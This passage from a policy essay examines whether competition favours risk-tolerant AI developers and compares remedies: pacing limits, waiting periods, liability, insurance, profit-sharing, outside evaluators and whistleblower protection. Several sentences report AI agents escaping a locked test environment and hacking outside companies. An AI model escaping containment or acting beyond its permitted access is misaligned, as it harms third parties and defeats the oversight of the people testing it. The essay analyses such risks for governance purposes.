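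Changes in the grades fit the idea of more extreme policies a little better. All three companies controlled by one person changed grade between December 2025 and July 2026, with Meta rising and xAI and DeepSeek falling. Only two of the other five companies graded in both editions changed. But if the five changes had fallen at random among the eight companies, they would have included all three 18% of the time.

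Formally sharing control also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and the reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Anthropic has a stronger check, which requires approval from its board and trust, but it applies only when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision.

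## What could weaken or reverse the selection

Policies and other measures could make the frontier more cautious by changing which company leads, what it gains by being fast, who pays for accidents, who makes the decisions, or which employees stay. These measures act on different causes, so a law that greatly reduces rivalry may have no effect on optimism.

### Keeping a careful company in front

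The selection would reverse if careful companies were more likely than others to reach the frontier and stay there. Anthropic's founders hoped to show that a careful company could do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. In his view, a careful company can therefore make its own models safer, and also other companies' models if they copy its methods. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

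Hiring is his main example. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name practices that didn't influence them.

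Mowshowitz's larger objection is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

A simple calculation shows what the strategy depends on. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company is the first to build a dangerously powerful system, and let *k* be the chance of disaster if it is. Without the company, the chance of disaster is *r*. Its presence makes the others hurry, which adds *a* to the risk if one of them is first. The company lowers the overall risk if

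*q* × (*r* − *k*) > (1 − *q*) × *a*

If *q* is a third, *r* is 20% and *k* is 10%, the company helps as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk from the others. If the company becomes less cautious and *k* rises to 18%, that limit falls to 1 percentage point. But if rivals copy its safety work, *a* can be negative, in which case the company lowers the risk even if it never leads.

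Erosion of safety commitments is a serious concern, because Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf thinks Amodei should have less power over the pace of AI.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. For example, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

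The delay may have set Anthropic back more than it slowed AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continued during it. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. It also leaves out any gains the company made in security and alignment. The delay is still good evidence of caution, because the company lost time in a close race.

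Other companies make similar claims. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Readers can't tell from statements like these which company is careful, because a reckless company could make them too.

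Better evidence would be rivals adopting a practice that put them at a disadvantage soon after the careful company did, without a law or an accident forcing them to. Something like this happened in November 2026, but OpenAI went first. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how quickly the company's models were improving, although he said this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published its own figures in response. Companies do seem to copy one another's openness, but in this case Anthropic did not have to lead.

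Companies also copy less careful behaviour. Four of them have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which is the opposite of what Amodei's theory predicts. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could make that promise easier to check by publishing in advance which test results would convince it.

### Limits on speed

A common limit would reduce the reward for rushing even if the most careful company didn't win. The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the tools for such a limit. As thezvi points out, it requests the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

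The US government can already hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The petition is broader because it concerns the pace of the whole frontier.

Amodei's November proposals go further. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block both public releases and the use of dangerous models inside a company. He also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

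This wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If each new generation of models takes 90 days to develop, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to at most 150 days. If AI shortens development to 20 days, the same wait could quadruple the cycle to 80 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the wait but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks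 a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six waits would total at most 84 days, but if no rival did the same, they could use up most of a lead of a few months. A unilateral wait can change which company is ahead without making the world much safer.

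In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better prediction. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's original proposal.

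Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but criticized the use of perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them skills such as writing code. Companies could also game the measure easily. A limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could make a model more capable without changing its score.

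A limit that is easy to game could also worsen the selection, because the companies most willing to exploit the loophole would move ahead of those that respected its purpose. Pachocki's proposal partly addresses this by combining perplexity with other measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

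A harder problem is that some developers may refuse to join an agreement. If two careful companies agree to stop at 100 points on some capability scale while a third, at 94 points, keeps gaining 2 points a month, the third draws level after three months and then leads. The agreement has caused the selection it was meant to prevent, by removing the careful companies from the front. In Polborn's model, the restraint doesn't improve safety even in the meantime, because the least careful developer determines the danger for everyone.

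The careful companies could agree to resume if an outsider came close to catching up. That would protect their lead, but the race would restart with more dangerous models. Voluntary restraint works better if rivals respond to it, as in the Chicago model, where a believable promise to slow down also slows the others. Otherwise, someone has to hold back the developers who refuse to slow down. A government can do that at home, and Amodei wants the United States to hold talks with China while keeping export controls in place. OpenAI's leaders agree that shared rules are necessary so that careful companies aren't left behind. But Constantin notes that they have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

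### Making developers pay

Liability addresses a different cause of haste by making developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders, but only if the law sets liability at the right level.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it for another period. A safe product earns a profit and benefits customers. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and its maker pays for only part of the damage. When there is only one company, its interests match society's if

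liability = damage × profit / (profit + benefit to customers)

If customers gain three times as much as the company earns, the company should pay for a quarter of the damage. It receives only a quarter of the total benefit, so full liability would delay some products that are worth releasing.

Competition complicates this, because the company that releases first wins a larger share of the later market. This example uses the paper's formulas with invented numbers. A safe product earns the whole industry $100 billion in profit per period. There is a 55% chance that both companies' products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Another period of testing would reveal which. If only one company releases now and its product is safe, it gets 80% of the market in the next period.

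| What the industry would pay for a catastrophe | Most profitable for the companies together | What competing companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Under $82 billion | Release now | Both release now |
| $82 billion to $106 billion | Wait | Both release now |
| $106 billion to $131 billion | Wait | Both release if each expects the other to; otherwise both wait |
| Over $131 billion | Wait | Both wait |

In the second and third rows, the companies may release untested products even though they would earn more together by waiting. Choi and colleagues conclude that liability should rise with the damage but will not end a race by itself. In this example, liability above $131 billion would end the race, but only if the companies could pay that much. If they had only $100 billion between them, they would both still release their products, even if a court could award $131 billion.

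The same limit applies to a single company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and could remove the risk for $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and its shareholders would rather take the chance. The major developers can probably pay ordinary damages, so the problem arises with catastrophes much larger than the accidents courts usually deal with.

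Compulsory insurance could help with some of these. If the law required the company to insure itself for $1 trillion, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be $10 billion. If an insurer waived most of that premium for companies with the precaution, it would be worth buying.

Insurance may also correct a bias that liability makes worse. A founder who thinks a 1% risk is 0.1% expects to pay a tenth as much in damages as one who estimates it correctly. Heavy liability could therefore drive out people who estimate the risk correctly and leave those who underestimate it. Choi and colleagues discuss a related model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which even a tax on expected harm fails to produce the best outcome, because regulators can't observe what developers believe. With compulsory insurance, the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the founder's.

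This insurance is hard to price because insurers have no record of severe AI accidents. If a developer can choose among many insurers, it will tend to pick the one that most underestimates the risk, which is the winner's curse again. An insurer may also be unable to pay $1 trillion, and no policy could compensate anyone after human extinction. Insurance therefore suits accidents that would bankrupt a developer but not its insurer. For the worst cases, courts could instead award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

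Amodei says new safety laws should not weaken existing liability and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he would hold companies responsible only when they failed to take reasonable care. Under that rule, victims would bear the losses from an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented, so part of the externality would remain. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own.

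Higher liability could also make companies too slow to release products. In Choi and colleagues' model, when testing reveals little, both companies may hold back a product worth trying, each waiting for the other to release first so that it can learn from the other's mistakes. This concern applies less to systems that could cause irreversible harm, because the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage.

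### Sharing the gains

Companies would have less reason to rush if they also benefited when a rival won. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the losers get nothing, and the chance of disaster is 80%. That chance falls to 60% if an agreement gives the losers half the value of winning.

Polborn's model allows a similar calculation. The gain from loosening safety depends on the difference between the winner's payoff and the loser's, while the cost depends on how much everyone would lose in a catastrophe. At equal safety levels, the pressure on a company to loosen its safety is proportional to

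(winner's payoff − loser's payoff) / (1 + average payoff)

where a catastrophe costs everyone 1. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. The pressure is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the winner keeps 0.75 and gives the loser 0.25, it falls to 0.33. A tax that took half the prize and gave it to neither company would reduce the pressure only to 0.40, because the companies would then have less to lose from a catastrophe. By this measure, sharing a prize is safer than shrinking it.

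However, a company has to believe that its rivals would pay. A contract that divides profits can't easily divide fame, military power or control over an AI system that no one else can match. Competition law may also restrict agreements between rivals to pool their profits. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player's preferences matter most, so an agreement that left out that player would achieve little.

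Governments can also reduce the advantage of being first. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers an alternative to the leader's product. But nobody can recall open weights once they are public, so this could make a dangerous model available to everyone. Choi and colleagues also want academics to have better access to computing power and data, so that the industry relies less on a few similar methods. In their model, companies with similar technology are more likely to race, because each expects its rival's product to be safe if its own is, and so wants to capture the market first.

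### Letting outsiders decide

Under liability, each developer still judges the risk for itself. A regulator can give someone else a say, so that the most optimistic company no longer decides alone. This achieves part of the aim of the principle of conformity without relying on companies to restrain themselves.

In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, ten companies consider a step worth −1, and there is an 82% chance that at least one takes it. If a single agency with equally accurate but independent judgement also has to approve the step, the chance drops to 13%. But the agency would also wrongly block a step worth +1 about 16% of the time.

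| Who has to approve | Chance that at least one of ten companies takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| Only the company | 82% |
| The company and any one of three evaluators it hires | 49% |
| The company and its own assigned evaluator | 22% |
| The company and one agency that judges for all | 13% |

Outside evaluation loses much of its value if companies can hire several evaluators and use the most favourable result, as the second row shows. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by having government agencies, or organizations they license, do the testing. The table is also based on the assumption that evaluators make different mistakes from developers. Evaluators who rely on the companies' data and methods will make many of the same mistakes.

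Better access would make outside evaluators more independent. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems and how the company uses its computing power. Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators. Such access could reveal risks from models that a company uses internally before anyone outside can test them, as OpenAI has done.

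Evaluators who only observe can't stop a company, so Amodei would also let the government block a model. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of AI risk is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the benefits of their own products against the risks to everyone else.

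The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company might accept that cost to stay ahead, so the power to restrict market access probably matters more, as it did for Cruise.

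However, the EU law may not cover the most dangerous stage of development. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a developer could cause serious harm before the Commission had any power over the model.

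Licences would go further by letting only approved developers build frontier models. The usual objection is that such rules protect existing companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 1% of a $5 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to suit itself.

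Licences could also preserve any existing bias toward risk tolerance. If cautious people and companies mostly stayed out when the industry began, a rule that keeps newcomers out would leave the less cautious ones in place. Regulators could reduce this danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models, paying for small developers' tests and requiring incumbents to pass the same tests as newcomers to get a licence.

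Legislation may also come too late because political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Protecting employees who object

Regulators and evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns publicly. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism.

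They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. An employee who believes a legal product is dangerous may therefore have little protection. Mandatory risk assessments would partly close this gap, because a company that hid a serious danger could then be breaking the law, and whistleblower laws could protect an employee who reported it.

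Whistleblower protection might also keep more worried people at the frontier, but its overall effect on the staff would probably be small. If protection lowered the yearly departure rate of worried employees in the earlier example from 20% to 15%, their share of the staff would rise from 33% to 40% in a company of constant size, but only from about 48% to 49% in one that doubles every year. The main benefit is that outsiders learn about dangers sooner, even if the employees who report them eventually leave.

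Companies can object that employees may misjudge a risk or expose secrets that would help an attacker. A confidential channel to a regulator or an embedded evaluator would reduce both problems, because someone with expertise could check an employee's report before it became public. Such a channel would also help people like Porteus, who worried about the gene-editing experiment but did not know whom to tell.

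Safety staff who feel sidelined, as many at OpenAI apparently did, would also need authority over decisions, such as the power to delay a release until the board had heard their case. A chief executive could get around this by appointing a more agreeable safety chief. To prevent that, the board could control the appointment, and the company could be required to tell its regulator whenever it overruled or dismissed the safety chief. Even then, safety staff who own shares would have a financial reason to approve a profitable release.

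### Which measure addresses which cause

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company at the frontier | Careful developers falling behind | It may speed up the race |
| Common limits and waiting periods | Pressure from rivals | Developers who refuse to join |
| Liability | Harm that falls on others | Optimists, and damage beyond a company's assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm that falls on others, and founders' optimism | Accidents too large for insurers |
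| Sharing the gains | The winner-take-all prize | Power and fame are hard to share |
| Licences and outside evaluators | The most optimistic company deciding alone | Mistakes that evaluators share with developers |
| Whistleblower protection and authority for safety staff | Worried employees leaving or keeping quiet | Worried people who never apply |
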